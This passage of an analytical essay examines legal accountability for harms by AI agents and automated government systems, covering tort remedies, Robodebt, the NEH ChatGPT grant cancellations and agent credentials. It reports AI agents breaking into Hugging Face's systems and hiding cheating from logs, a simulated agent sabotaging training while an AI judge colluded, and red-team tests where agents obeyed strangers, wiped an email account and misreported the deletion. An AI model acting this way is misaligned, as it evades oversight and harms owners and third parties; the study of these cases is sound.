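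Lawsuits sometimes produce answers for people outside the case. In May 2026 a trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought out the diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and testimony by a former director, Tasha McCauley, about a "toxic culture of lying". Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that Florida now relies on this evidence in its own lawsuit. Musk could afford to take the case to trial, but most people who sue a company cannot. Fewer than 2% of civil cases in American federal courts reach trial, and judges often let companies keep the documents they hand over confidential. German courts give claimants much less access to an opponent's files.

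### Paying more victims and asking fewer questions

Goldberg and Zipursky's theory concerns people who have suffered a wrong. It fits negligence well, because to find the insurer negligent, a court has to compare what it did with what a careful insurer would have done. The court therefore has to ask how the insurer tested the agent, whether anyone followed up complaints, and why no employee checked a suspension before it took effect.

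Under strict liability, the customer has to show only that the agent suspended her claim, that this harmed her and how much she lost. The insurer could concede all three points and pay her without explaining the decision. Strict liability therefore compensates more victims than negligence does, but it requires less explanation from companies. According to a digest on the Cato Institute's website, Cooter classes strict liability as a price and negligence as a sanction.

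That gives critics of the pricing view a reason to prefer negligence, but the insurer has to explain itself only if somebody can afford to sue. Suppose that proving the insurer careless requires paying an engineer 50,000 dollars to study its records. No customer would spend that to recover 3,000 dollars. If all 1,000 customers sued together, the engineer would cost each of them 50 dollars and the case would be worth bringing. Without such a joint suit, the insurer could handle small claims carelessly and never have to explain itself, while under strict liability it would at least have to pay.

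Plaintiffs can claim both negligence and strict liability in the same suit. Florida's complaint against OpenAI, for instance, alleges negligence, gross negligence, and strict liability for defective design and failure to warn. But a defendant can accept strict liability and then argue that evidence about its conduct is no longer relevant.

Airlines and their regulators avoid the dilemma by separating the payment from the explanation. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline must compensate an injured passenger on an international flight up to a fixed sum, whether or not anyone was careless. Government investigators separately determine why the accident happened and publish their findings. American courts cannot admit the investigators' conclusions about probable cause in a suit for damages. The independent investigations of AI incidents that METR has called for would work similarly, and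 they suit rare disasters such as the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody will investigate a single mishandled kitchen claim this way, but an insurance regulator could examine a sample of suspended claims each year.

### How the questions go unasked

When one customer sues, a full explanation may help many others. Suppose a trial would reveal the payout target and prompt another 100 customers to claim $3,000 each. Avoiding that trial is worth up to $300,000 to the insurer, so it can offer the customer $20,000 for her $3,000 claim if she drops the suit and tells nobody. She would be sensible to accept, but the other 100 customers would lose out under a deal they were not party to.

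Public authorities make similar bargains. In 2011 the US Securities and Exchange Commission agreed to settle a case against Citigroup over the sale of mortgage investments. The bank would pay 285 million dollars without admitting or denying the allegations. Judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve the deal because he could not tell whether it was fair without knowing what had happened. An appeals court overturned his decision in 2014, reasoning that settlements serve practical purposes and that judges should not insist on admissions. The Australian government settled a class action over its Robodebt scheme without admitting liability, and the public learned most of the reasons for the scheme's failure from a later inquiry.

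Companies can also use contracts to keep customers from going to trial. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained that AT&T had charged them $30.22 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. Their contract required private arbitration and barred them from joining with other customers. The US Supreme Court enforced it, although California's courts had treated such bans as unfair. Arbitrators usually meet in private, allow fewer demands for documents and publish no precedent. The flooded customer may still be able to go to court, because some American states do not allow compulsory arbitration clauses in insurance policies. Someone who rents a personal AI agent from a software company would not have that protection.

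Liability insurance can also spare a company from explaining its agent's decision. The insurer that pays the damages normally controls the defence and decides whether to settle. Its staff want to close the case cheaply and have no reason to find out how the agent reached its decision. The company pays a somewhat higher premium the next year, and the manager who set the target may never hear about the case.

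Finally, the victim may decide not to sue. Hugging Face had an unusually strong case after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, because OpenAI had publicly admitted it. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNN that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for long litigation against the largest AI developers, according to the Russian news report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes him as strongly believing that there was "no malicious intent".

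Delangue instead asked OpenAI for two things, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. He wanted it to publish the agents' traces, the record of everything they did, and to commit $100 million worth of computing power for building better defences against such attacks. In an interview that CBS News published as *Transcript* (2026), he said the traces would show what the engineers had asked for and what steps the agents took, so that people could tell whether a person, the surrounding system or the AI had gone wrong.

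These are demands for reasons and for protection against a repeat, both of which the customer with the 3,000-dollar cheque lacks. Neither would have repaid Hugging Face for its own losses. But by giving up the lawsuit, Delangue gave up the power to compel disclosure. When CNN asked whether OpenAI had agreed to provide the computing power, he said only that the talks were good. OpenAI published its own report in August but limited what outside researchers could examine.

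Civil recourse theory does little for the public here, because it gives the power to sue to the person who was wronged. She may choose not to sue, and nobody else can sue in her place. The non-profit LASST did sue OpenAI, but its suit may fail because the agents never attacked LASST. Delangue himself wants the law to fill this gap, and told CBS News that cyberattacks by agents must stay illegal, that the companies behind them must be accountable, and that disclosure should be mandatory.

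### Remedies beyond compensation

An American jury can award punitive damages on top of compensation if the defendant behaved badly enough, for example maliciously or fraudulently. Most other countries forbid punitive damages or allow them only in narrow circumstances. They can make the insurer pay more than it gained, and they make its motives relevant, so a company cannot keep its reasons out of court by conceding that it has to pay. Many liability policies exclude punitive damages and some states forbid insuring them, in which case the company has to pay them itself.

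A case against the insurer State Farm shows both uses of damages and a limit on them. Jurors in Utah heard evidence that the company had a national scheme to meet its financial goals by capping claim payouts, much like the manager's target. Utah's highest court upheld punitive damages of 145 million dollars against 1 million in compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court overturned the award. It objected to punishing State Farm for conduct that had nothing to do with the plaintiffs, and held that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

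That leaves just enough room in the insurer's case if one customer in five sues, because the 25,000 dollars needed to cancel its gain is a little over eight times each customer's loss. If only one in ten sues, the necessary award is 50,000 dollars, nearly 17 times the loss, and would probably not survive an appeal. Punitive damages therefore work least well where harms are small and most victims don't sue. Cooter also complains that juries get so little guidance that punitive awards in the 1990s ranged from a tenth of the compensation to 410,000 times as much. An insurer that never learned what its agent was doing could also deny that it had acted maliciously or fraudulently.

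Unlike damages, an injunction gives victims some control over whether the harm happens again. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory explains why that control matters more with agents than with human staff. His example is a scientist who could make a failing physics simulation finish by loosening one of its accuracy checks. She knows the shortcut may damage her career, and this affects her choice as she makes it. An agent with the same task can predict that loosening the check will hide a problem, but it has no career to lose. Legal liability falls on the organisation, so it can affect the agent's choice only if it leads the organisation to set controls beforehand.

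DeBardeleben therefore recommends that the process that proposes an action should never be the only one to approve it. One component might draft a change, another with a different task might examine the evidence for it, and sensitive actions might wait for separate approval. He warns that a second AI model is not necessarily an independent check. In a simulation by the AI developer Anthropic, an agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed, and the AI judge reviewing its work did not report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

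For the insurer, such a control could be a reviewer with no payout target who checks every suspension before it takes effect. Suppose the reviewer costs 4 million dollars a year and prevents all the wrongful suspensions. If the insurer only has to pay 3 million in damages, the choice remains its own, and it will not hire the reviewer. A court that considers the suspensions wrong, whatever they save, could remove that choice with an injunction requiring the insurer to hire one.

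Orders of this kind need supervision, and judges are not well placed to run a claims department. The same 1985 collection of digests that covers Cooter's article includes the political scientist Michael Greve's complaint that, under court-ordered desegregation, the judge in charge of Boston's schools had ended up distributing basketballs and ordering new locks. AI agents would be harder to supervise than schools in one respect, because a company can replace the underlying model a week after the judge has approved the safeguards.

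Legislators can also give people a right to an explanation that does not depend on a lawsuit. Under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that has made a decision about them using certain high-risk AI systems. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person does not have to prove a loss or show that the deployer was careless.

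Article 86 would probably not help the flooded customer even if she lived in Europe. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, but in insurance it covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, which leaves out home insurance and claims handling. Article 86 also refers to decisions that the deployer takes on the basis of a system's output. This wording fits a clerk who consults a score better than an agent that suspends the claim itself, although a court could get round this by treating the agent as the insurer's tool.

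The EU's data protection law may serve her better. It covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. When a company makes such a decision to carry out a contract, the customer can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the outcome. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who had failed an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract. It held that the company must explain clearly how it actually used her data, and that handing over a formula is not enough. These rights come closest to supplying both reasons and a chance of reversal, but they give a customer no say in how the agent treats anyone else.

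Suing an executive targets a person who could have changed the decision. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that they ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company and concealed serious risks, including risks to children. WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports that the state wants to hold Altman personally liable. The suit concerns conversations with a chatbot, not the actions of an autonomous agent, but a state could use the same approach against the head of a company whose agents caused harm.

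Florida is asking for more than compensation. According to Tom's Hardware, it wants a court to declare ChatGPT a public nuisance, permanently ban OpenAI from collecting data on children under 13, and impose penalties of up to 10,000 dollars for each wilful violation. Similar per-violation penalties came to 375 million dollars in New Mexico's case against Meta, where a jury found 75,000 violations at up to 5,000 dollars each. The state later won another 567 million dollars to address the nuisance. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that in late September Florida also asked a court to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails.

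Naming Altman as a defendant does less to get answers than it seems to, because a plaintiff can question an executive as a witness without suing him. It does put his own money and reputation at risk, although companies commonly pay their executives' legal costs and insure them against claims. He may not remain a defendant for long, because his lawyers have reserved the argument that Florida's courts have no personal jurisdiction over him, which they could use to seek his dismissal. Choosing the right executive would be harder at an insurer, where one manager may have set the payout target and another connected the agent to the claim files. Some proposals would settle this in advance by requiring a named manager for every agent.

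The arguments in Florida's case against OpenAI have so far been mostly about where to hold the trial. OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, and a judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). OpenAI is also defending separate suits by survivors of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University and by victims' families, who blame its chatbot. On 25 November, the company asked a federal court to dismiss several of these suits, arguing that the law does not recognise such claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If the judge agrees, those plaintiffs will receive no damages and will lose the chance to question anyone at OpenAI under oath.

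## Governments as deployers

A customer who distrusts her insurer's AI agent can switch insurers, but someone who lives on a disability benefit can't switch agencies, because only one pays it. Suppose the agency tells an AI agent to reduce overpayments and gives it access to claimants' bank records. The agent finds that a woman has received $2,000, which was a loan from her sister, treats it as undeclared income and stops her benefit. As at the insurer, a manager set the goal, but nobody chose the criterion the agent used or reviewed her file before the benefit stopped. However, a government agency has powers over her, and duties to explain its decisions to her, that an insurer doesn't have.

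### Suing the state

An insurer that thinks it has overpaid a customer has to sue her and prove it to get the money back. Many benefits agencies can deduct the debt from later payments or take it out of a tax refund without going to court, so the claimant has to start the dispute, with less money than before.

A person harmed by a government's AI agent will find damages harder to get than one harmed by a firm's. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a government without its consent. The US Congress gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which allows claims for negligence by federal employees. Software is not an employee, so the claimant would have to identify a negligent employee behind the agent. The Act excludes punitive damages, decisions that involve policy judgement, and claims based on misrepresentation, and the Supreme Court has held that it also excludes strict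 liability. Jake Moffatt, who won his case against Air Canada because its chatbot had misinformed him, would probably have lost a similar case against a US federal agency.

Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder, had a similar problem that did not involve a chatbot. He asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing his disability pension, relied on an out-of-date answer and lost six months of payments. In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to restore them because only Congress can authorise federal spending. The rule has a good democratic justification, since without it any official could spend public money by making a mistake. It also means that an agency can often refuse to honour a false promise by its agent that an insurer would have to honour.

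Compensation for people harmed by a government's software can depend on whether the government is immune from their claims, as it did in Michigan. Between 2013 and 2015, the state's unemployment agency let software called MiDAS decide by itself that people had committed fraud. The software accused about 40,000 people, and the agency seized wages and tax refunds. The state later reviewed some 22,000 of the accusations and found 93% of them wrong. Michigan argued that the victims could not claim damages from it for violating their constitutional rights. In 2022 the state's supreme court ruled by a single vote that they could, and Michigan settled for $20 million.

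When a government does pay damages, the money comes from taxpayers, including the victims. A minister who takes credit for a saving may have moved on before a court orders repayment, as may the insurance manager with a bonus for lower payouts, so damages do little to deter either of them. The minister has more to fear from exposure while still in office.

### Reasons, review and the official the law names

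An insurer can suspend a claim for any reason its contract allows, but an agency needs a legal power for everything it does. On judicial review, a judge can cancel a decision if the agency lacked the power to make it, skipped a required step or had no rational basis for it. The claimant does not have to prove that anybody was careless. For everyday mistakes she can usually appeal to a tribunal, which can look at the sister's loan and restore the benefit.

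In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that welfare claimants have a right to a hearing before their payments stop, but in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) it allowed disability benefits to stop before a hearing. The woman in the example might therefore live without her benefit for months before she gets a hearing about the loan.

American courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency had at the time, and its lawyers can't supply better ones later. This rule could cause trouble for agencies that use AI agents, because an AI agent asked a month later why it stopped someone's benefits may generate a sensible reason that played no part in its decision. A court that insists on the original reason would need the AI agent's records from when it made the decision.

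Statutes usually give the power to make a decision to a particular office-holder, such as a minister or the head of a department. In *Carltona v. Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal explained that civil servants may decide in a minister's name because the minister answers to parliament for their actions. It's less clear that a minister can leave a decision to software. If nobody with the power to decide has considered the matter, there may be no decision in law.

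In 2014 an Australian tax official used a computer template to produce a letter telling a taxpayer named Pintarich that he could clear his debt by paying about 839,000 Australian dollars. He arranged a loan and paid. The Tax Office then said that he still owed interest and that nobody had decided to waive it. In 2018 two of three Federal Court judges agreed with the Tax Office, holding that a decision requires a mental process and that no official had gone through one about the interest. The third judge warned that the law's idea of a decision had to keep up with automation.

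In *Pintarich*, the Tax Office disowned a letter that its own computer had produced, and won. The case is therefore better evidence for the forecast than Air Canada's failed defence. But a legislature can prevent this outcome with one sentence. Australia's social security law already counts a decision made by a computer program as the decision of the department's head.

Ministers can also lose their jobs over what their departments do. In January 2021 the whole Dutch cabinet resigned because the tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using risk-scoring software that treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. Two months later, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the most seats again, and he stayed in office. Voters choose between whole programmes of government, so an election is an imprecise way to judge one benefits system.

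### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran into nearly all of these safeguards, yet it lasted more than four years. Its software was simple automation, not an AI agent. It took the yearly income that a person's employers had reported to the Tax Office and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If a student earned 13,000 Australian dollars between July and December, then drew a benefit from January to June while earning nothing, the software treated her as having earned 500 dollars every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported no income. Unless she could show otherwise, often with payslips that were years old, the government demanded money back.

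Officials wrote this rule, and anyone who read it could see the flaw. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt. From 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal, Terry Carney, repeatedly ruled the same way. The department did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish his rulings, other people with debts never learned of them. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. The government conceded that such a debt was unlawful only in November 2019, in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato. Judicial review could have stopped the scheme years earlier if the government had let a case reach judgment.

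By the time a judge approved a class action settlement over the Robodebt scheme in 2021, the Australian government had accepted that it had raised 1.76 billion dollars of unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and collected about 751 million from 381,000 of them. It repaid that money, cancelled the remaining debts and added 112 million in compensation, which is less than 300 dollars for each person who had paid. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another 475 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a press statement from a government formed by the former opposition party, gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims.

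The explanation came from that Royal Commission, an inquiry with power to compel witnesses, which the same party had promised in its election campaign. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (The New Daily, 2023). She also found that Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, had taken the proposal to cabinet without necessary information about what it involved. Another former minister, Stuart Robert, told the inquiry that he had publicly defended the scheme despite private doubts because cabinet ministers have to support government policy. Ministerial responsibility is supposed to make ministers explain decisions to the public, but it gave Robert a reason to say things he did not believe.

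Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate but changed course after its inspector criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest. In March 2026, eleven years after the cabinet proposal, NACC (2026) reported that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to independent MP Kate Chaney's statement *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), the commission found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation. Both findings concern deceiving people who were entitled to an explanation, rather than the debts themselves.

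The commission made no corruption finding against Morrison, one of the six. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), he says that it also cleared him of misleading cabinet. Andrew Wilkie (2026), another independent MP, pointed out that the commission had referred nobody for prosecution. A separate inquiry in 2024 found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times, but it could not punish those who had already left.

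People harmed by Robodebt received a far fuller account of what went wrong than most victims of a company get. But they got it only after a change of government, and the government that ran the scheme won the 2019 election while the scheme was still running. The safeguards may not have changed the agencies much either. In *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues* (2026), the Australian Greens, a party critical of both governments, cite an Ombudsman's finding that the welfare department and Services Australia had not complied with social security law for six years. Services Australia also runs the Medicare portal that an OpenAI agent broke into.

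### A chatbot and 1,400 grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over 100 million dollars, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), an agency that funds scholarship. The cancellation notices gave general reasons, such as the agency's changed priorities. A lawsuit revealed that the government had used ChatGPT in choosing which grants to cancel, which the notices didn't mention. The federal judge Colleen McMahon decided the case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, on 7 May 2026.

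The agency's staff had already rated grants by how closely they touched on subjects that President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding, above all diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two men in their twenties with no experience of grants or the humanities, then arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team in the President's office. Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those staff had rated as unrelated to the banned subjects, so he pasted each grant's short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and a reason in under 120 characters.

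Fox admitted that he had not defined DEI for ChatGPT and was unsure how it understood the term. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry had lobbied city governments. It also answered yes for a project to digitise books with movable flaps, on the grounds that this promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had not read any of the grant applications.

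Under the law that created the agency, its chairperson makes the grants, with advice from a council of experts. The acting chairman, Michael McDonald, testified that he hadn't known about ChatGPT and did not think AI was a suitable tool for the job. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that some of the reasons on the list showed no connection to DEI and that those grants should continue, but added, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. Fox had also told McDonald that they were "getting pressure from the top", which Cavanaugh admitted was a tactic to make McDonald move faster.

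DOGE staff drafted the notices, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from an outside email account. The notices invited recipients to contact McDonald with urgent questions, but a scholar who did would reach a man who had not chosen her grant for termination and could not restore it. Two of the agency's managers told grantees that DOGE had made the decision. Meanwhile, in a different case, the government was telling the Supreme Court that DOGE only gave advice.

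The government first produced 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, and none of them mentioned AI. After Judge McMahon ordered a proper search, it handed over about 3,700 more. She concluded that it had misrepresented the first set as complete. Agencies must give their genuine reasons for a decision, and she could not have reviewed this one under that rule without the additional documents.

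The government's lawyers argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only as an intermediary step, to bring out the context of the grants. McMahon read this as a claim that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. In a passage reproduced by SDNY Blog, which covers New York's federal courts, she compared it to a comedian's excuse that the devil made her do it. She held that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument" and that the law could not distinguish between the two. As in the Air Canada case, the judge stated the excuse more bluntly than the defendant had. Still, this is the clearest ruling so far that a government can't disown what its AI system produced.

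Sovereign immunity did not protect the government, because it does not cover officers who violate the Constitution or act without legal authority. McMahon found that the cancellations violated the Constitution by punishing grantees for their perceived views and sorting projects by race, religion and sex, and that DOGE lacked authority because Congress had never given it any power over the grants. The finding about authority would not have been available if McDonald had actually made the decision himself, even if he had relied on the same list.

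The judge ordered the government to withdraw the notices and tell every grantee about the ruling. She awarded no damages, because most contract claims against the federal government for more than 10,000 dollars belong in a different court. Her order also did not require the government to pay out the grants immediately. Several scholars said they had taken leave from their jobs because their grants required it, and by the time of the ruling they had waited 13 months. The agency has begun restoring the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

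The law worked here almost entirely as its defenders promise, exposing the real reasons and reversing the decision. But the plaintiffs included national associations with tens of thousands of members, which could pay lawyers to question officials under oath. A woman who has lost her disability benefit would normally go to a tribunal, where she could win her money back without anyone asking how the agent had chosen her.

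### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the cabinet member responsible for public procurement. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports his promise that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption", because nobody could bribe or intimidate Diella.

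Diella is not legally a minister, because Albania's constitution reserves that office for people eligible to sit in parliament, who must be adult citizens. The president's decree appointing Rama's government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the system. If Diella awards a contract wrongly, Rama must therefore answer to parliament, although he presented the system as a colleague with duties of its own.

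Rama's argument about bribery leaves out the people who choose the system's criteria and can change them. Companies can still bribe those people, and their influence on a tender would be harder to see than an official's signature. Start Magazine reports that Albanian prosecutors have been examining contracts worth several million euros at AKSHI, the state IT agency that developed Diella. Rama has defended the agency.

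The first lawsuit over Diella came from Anila Bisha, an actor who had lent her image and voice to an assistant on the government's website. According to bne IntelliNews' *Albanian actor says government used her likeness for 'AI minister'* (2026), she alleges that the government then used them for the minister without her permission. She asked the Administrative Court in Tirana to suspend Diella, and Tirana Times lists the defendants as the cabinet, a state-owned company, the IT agency and Rama. She could easily identify whom to sue because her complaint was about a contract they had made, whereas a company that lost a tender would have to find out who had set the criteria.

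### Discretion and something to lose

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, starts from the idea that citizens can accept an official's power over them because each official answers to a superior, in a chain that ends with someone voters can remove. The chain works only if the people in it care about penalties such as losing a promotion or going to prison. An engineer can build software that responds to penalties, but anyone with access can remove that response or erase the software's memory of the penalty. They argue that deleting a faulty agent isn't punishment, any more than swatting a fly is.

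If an agency treats an AI system as the decision-maker, blame goes to something that can't feel its effects, and people stop looking for the official who should have been blamed. Schmitz and Bryson call this an ethics sink. They argue that AI does not make such sinks inevitable, because people choose what records a system keeps and who signs for its output. Agencies should therefore assign every outcome to a human who has discretion and wants to avoid punishment, and an agency that doesn't is negligent.

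In the grants case, no one person clearly had both control over the decision and something to lose from it. McDonald's name and reputation were attached to the decision, but he had given up control over it. Fox and Cavanaugh had control, but the plaintiffs sued them only in their official capacities, so the ruling does not penalize them personally. In Robodebt, ministers and senior officials had wide discretion, but by the time anyone could judge their conduct, many had left and could no longer lose their jobs.

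Fear of punishment can also reduce answerability, because it gives officials a reason to hide their mistakes. The two corruption findings over Robodebt were for misleading other parts of the government. Schmitz and Bryson do not say how an agency should protect an official who admits early that its AI agent is making mistakes. Without such protection, their rule might lead officials to hide more.

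They are also too optimistic about checking an agent's work. They argue that officials don't need to understand how a model works, because they can compare its inputs with its outputs. That is easy when the system lists the points on which two documents disagree. But to check whether the 2,000 dollars was a loan, an official would have to ask the woman and look at her evidence, which takes about as long as deciding the case. An agency that did this for every suspension would lose most of the savings it bought the agent for. If it instead checked a sample of 500 suspensions and found 10 mistakes, it could expect about 1,000 among 50,000. An official could take responsibility for that error rate, but would not know which 1,000 people to pay back.

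Schmitz and Bryson also worry that identical software could replace thousands of officials with different consciences. They think this variety keeps a state stable, since some officials will question an instruction that others would carry out. Robodebt is a partial counterexample. Many officials doubted the scheme and it went ahead anyway, but the doubters left written advice that later inquiries relied on.

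### Rules on who answers

Several governments let computers make final decisions long before AI agents existed, and their rules already cover part of the problem. Germany has allowed fully automated administrative decisions since 2017, but only where a law permits them and an official would have no discretion. This rule allows a computer to calculate a tax bill, but it probably doesn't allow an agent to judge whether a claimant's explanation is believable.

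Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which federal departments have had to follow since 2020, comes closer to what Schmitz and Bryson want. It makes a senior official responsible for each system and requires departments to explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them. Departments rate each system's impact on a four-level scale, and at the top two levels a human must make the final decision. The directive doesn't ensure that this person exercises discretion, so they could still approve whatever the agent recommends.

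The White House budget office issued its current rules on federal agencies' use of AI on 3 April 2025, the same day Fox told McDonald that 1,208 cancellation notices had gone out. When an agency relies mainly on an AI system for a decision with serious effects on people, such as access to benefits, the rules call for human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can waive the requirements. Claimants generally cannot go to court to enforce the rules, because they are instructions from one part of the government to another.

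Under Britain's Social Security Act 1998, a computer can decide a benefit claim in place of an official, provided that an official is responsible for its operation. The Act does not require the agency to tell the claimant who that official is, or to give the official the power to restore the claimant's payments.

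## Tracing an agent's act to a person who can explain it

British law makes an official responsible for a benefits computer, but she can explain a claimant's case only if she can find out what the computer did. People who trust existing law expect finding out to be easier with AI agents than with human staff. A claims handler may forget why he held up a file, or say he has, but software can store every document it opens and every change it makes. Their opponents reply that a company with thousands of agents will collect more records than anyone can read, and that the reason for a decision may not be in them. OpenAI's experience with the Medicare portal partly supports both sides. It could reconstruct the break-in from its records, but its security team took almost eight weeks to find it there.

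### Credentials for software

To trace the suspension of the flooded customer's claim, the insurer has to know which agent suspended it, who gave that agent power over claims, what the agent did at each step, and which employee can explain and undo the suspension.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes using existing login technology to record an agent's identity and powers. When someone lets an app read their calendar without giving it their password, the calendar service issues the app a token, a digitally signed pass that limits what the app can do. The paper adds one token that identifies an agent and another that records which person delegated which powers to it. The insurer's head of claims might sign a token that, until the end of the year, lets the agent read claim files and suspend payments. The claims system would check the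 signature before each suspension and refuse if the agent tried to cancel a policy. If the log cites the token, anyone who reads it later can see who granted the power and which agent used it.

This helps only if the agent presents its token. The agent that broke into the builder's accounting server used his old password, so the server's log would show the builder visiting his own accounts. A server could refuse visitors without a token, but then the builder would need one too.

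By late 2026 the standards for this were still new. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data, has included login rules of this kind since 2025, but developers may leave them out. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an initiative on agent standards that prioritised identity and authorisation. *Agents of Chaos* calls it an open question whether current agents can support such standards.

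Companies seem to be behind even on simpler records. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten practitioners at organisations expanding their use of agents. Nearly all of them thought a company must start with an inventory of its agents and their owners. Some companies had let employees without technical training create thousands of agents, many of which had no clear owner.

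The interviewees also said that logs may not show who used an agent. A company's agents usually run with the access rights of whoever created them. In a hospital, an employee who is allowed to see patients' records can build an agent and share it with a colleague who is not. The colleague can then get the records by asking the agent, and the log may show only that the agent's creator opened them.

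Elsayed and Jones also surveyed 370 executives, of whom 76.1% rated audit trails of an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical. The figure doesn't show how many of their companies have them. Both work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so they have an interest in finding that companies need more of it.

### An agent that took orders from strangers

*Agents of Chaos* is the best-documented attempt to see who is responsible when agents deal with people other than their owners. The researchers gave six agents, each with a human owner, email accounts, access to a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

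A researcher who did not own the agent emailed it a made-up password and later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option, asked her to confirm, and went ahead. Its owner had to set up the email system again by hand. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message on the email provider's website.

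The researchers published the conversation, so nobody disputes who typed what. They still list five candidates for blame, without choosing among them: the woman who made the request, the agent, the owner who had set no access rules, the developers of the framework that let it run any command, and the company that trained the model. Davies's test rules out the agent, which cannot be accountable, but leaves four parties who could each have prevented the reset, so even a complete log does not establish who has to answer for it.

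The agent asked the wrong person for approval and had no reliable way to tell. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as the same stream of text, so a stranger can give it orders by claiming the authority to do so. Another researcher claimed a request was urgent and got a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. In another test, someone wrote to two agents claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Both checked by asking the owner's chat account whether it was genuine, but an impostor would also have said yes. Software outside the model has to verify who is giving the instructions. If the email system had required a token signed by the owner, the stranger's approval would have had no effect.

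The record also has to be kept where the agent can't change it. The agents in the study could rewrite their own memory and instruction files. Painter, the president of METR, testified that the agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to hide their cheating and tried to interfere with logs (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

The study was meant to find weaknesses, not to measure how often they cause trouble, and its agents also resisted some attacks. One repeatedly refused to forge an email, no matter what harmless purpose the researcher gave. But a single case is enough to show that an agent can cause damage on a stranger's authority without its owner's knowledge.

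### Which agent, at which step

Suppose the insurer's log is complete and nobody has tampered with it. An investigator still has to find the mistake, which researchers call failure attribution. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) gives a common definition. For an agent *i* and a step *t* in a failed run, let

Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1 if correcting what agent *i* did at step *t* would have made the run succeed, and 0 otherwise.

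Any pair with Δ = 1 is a decisive error. A run may contain several, and by convention the root cause is the earliest.

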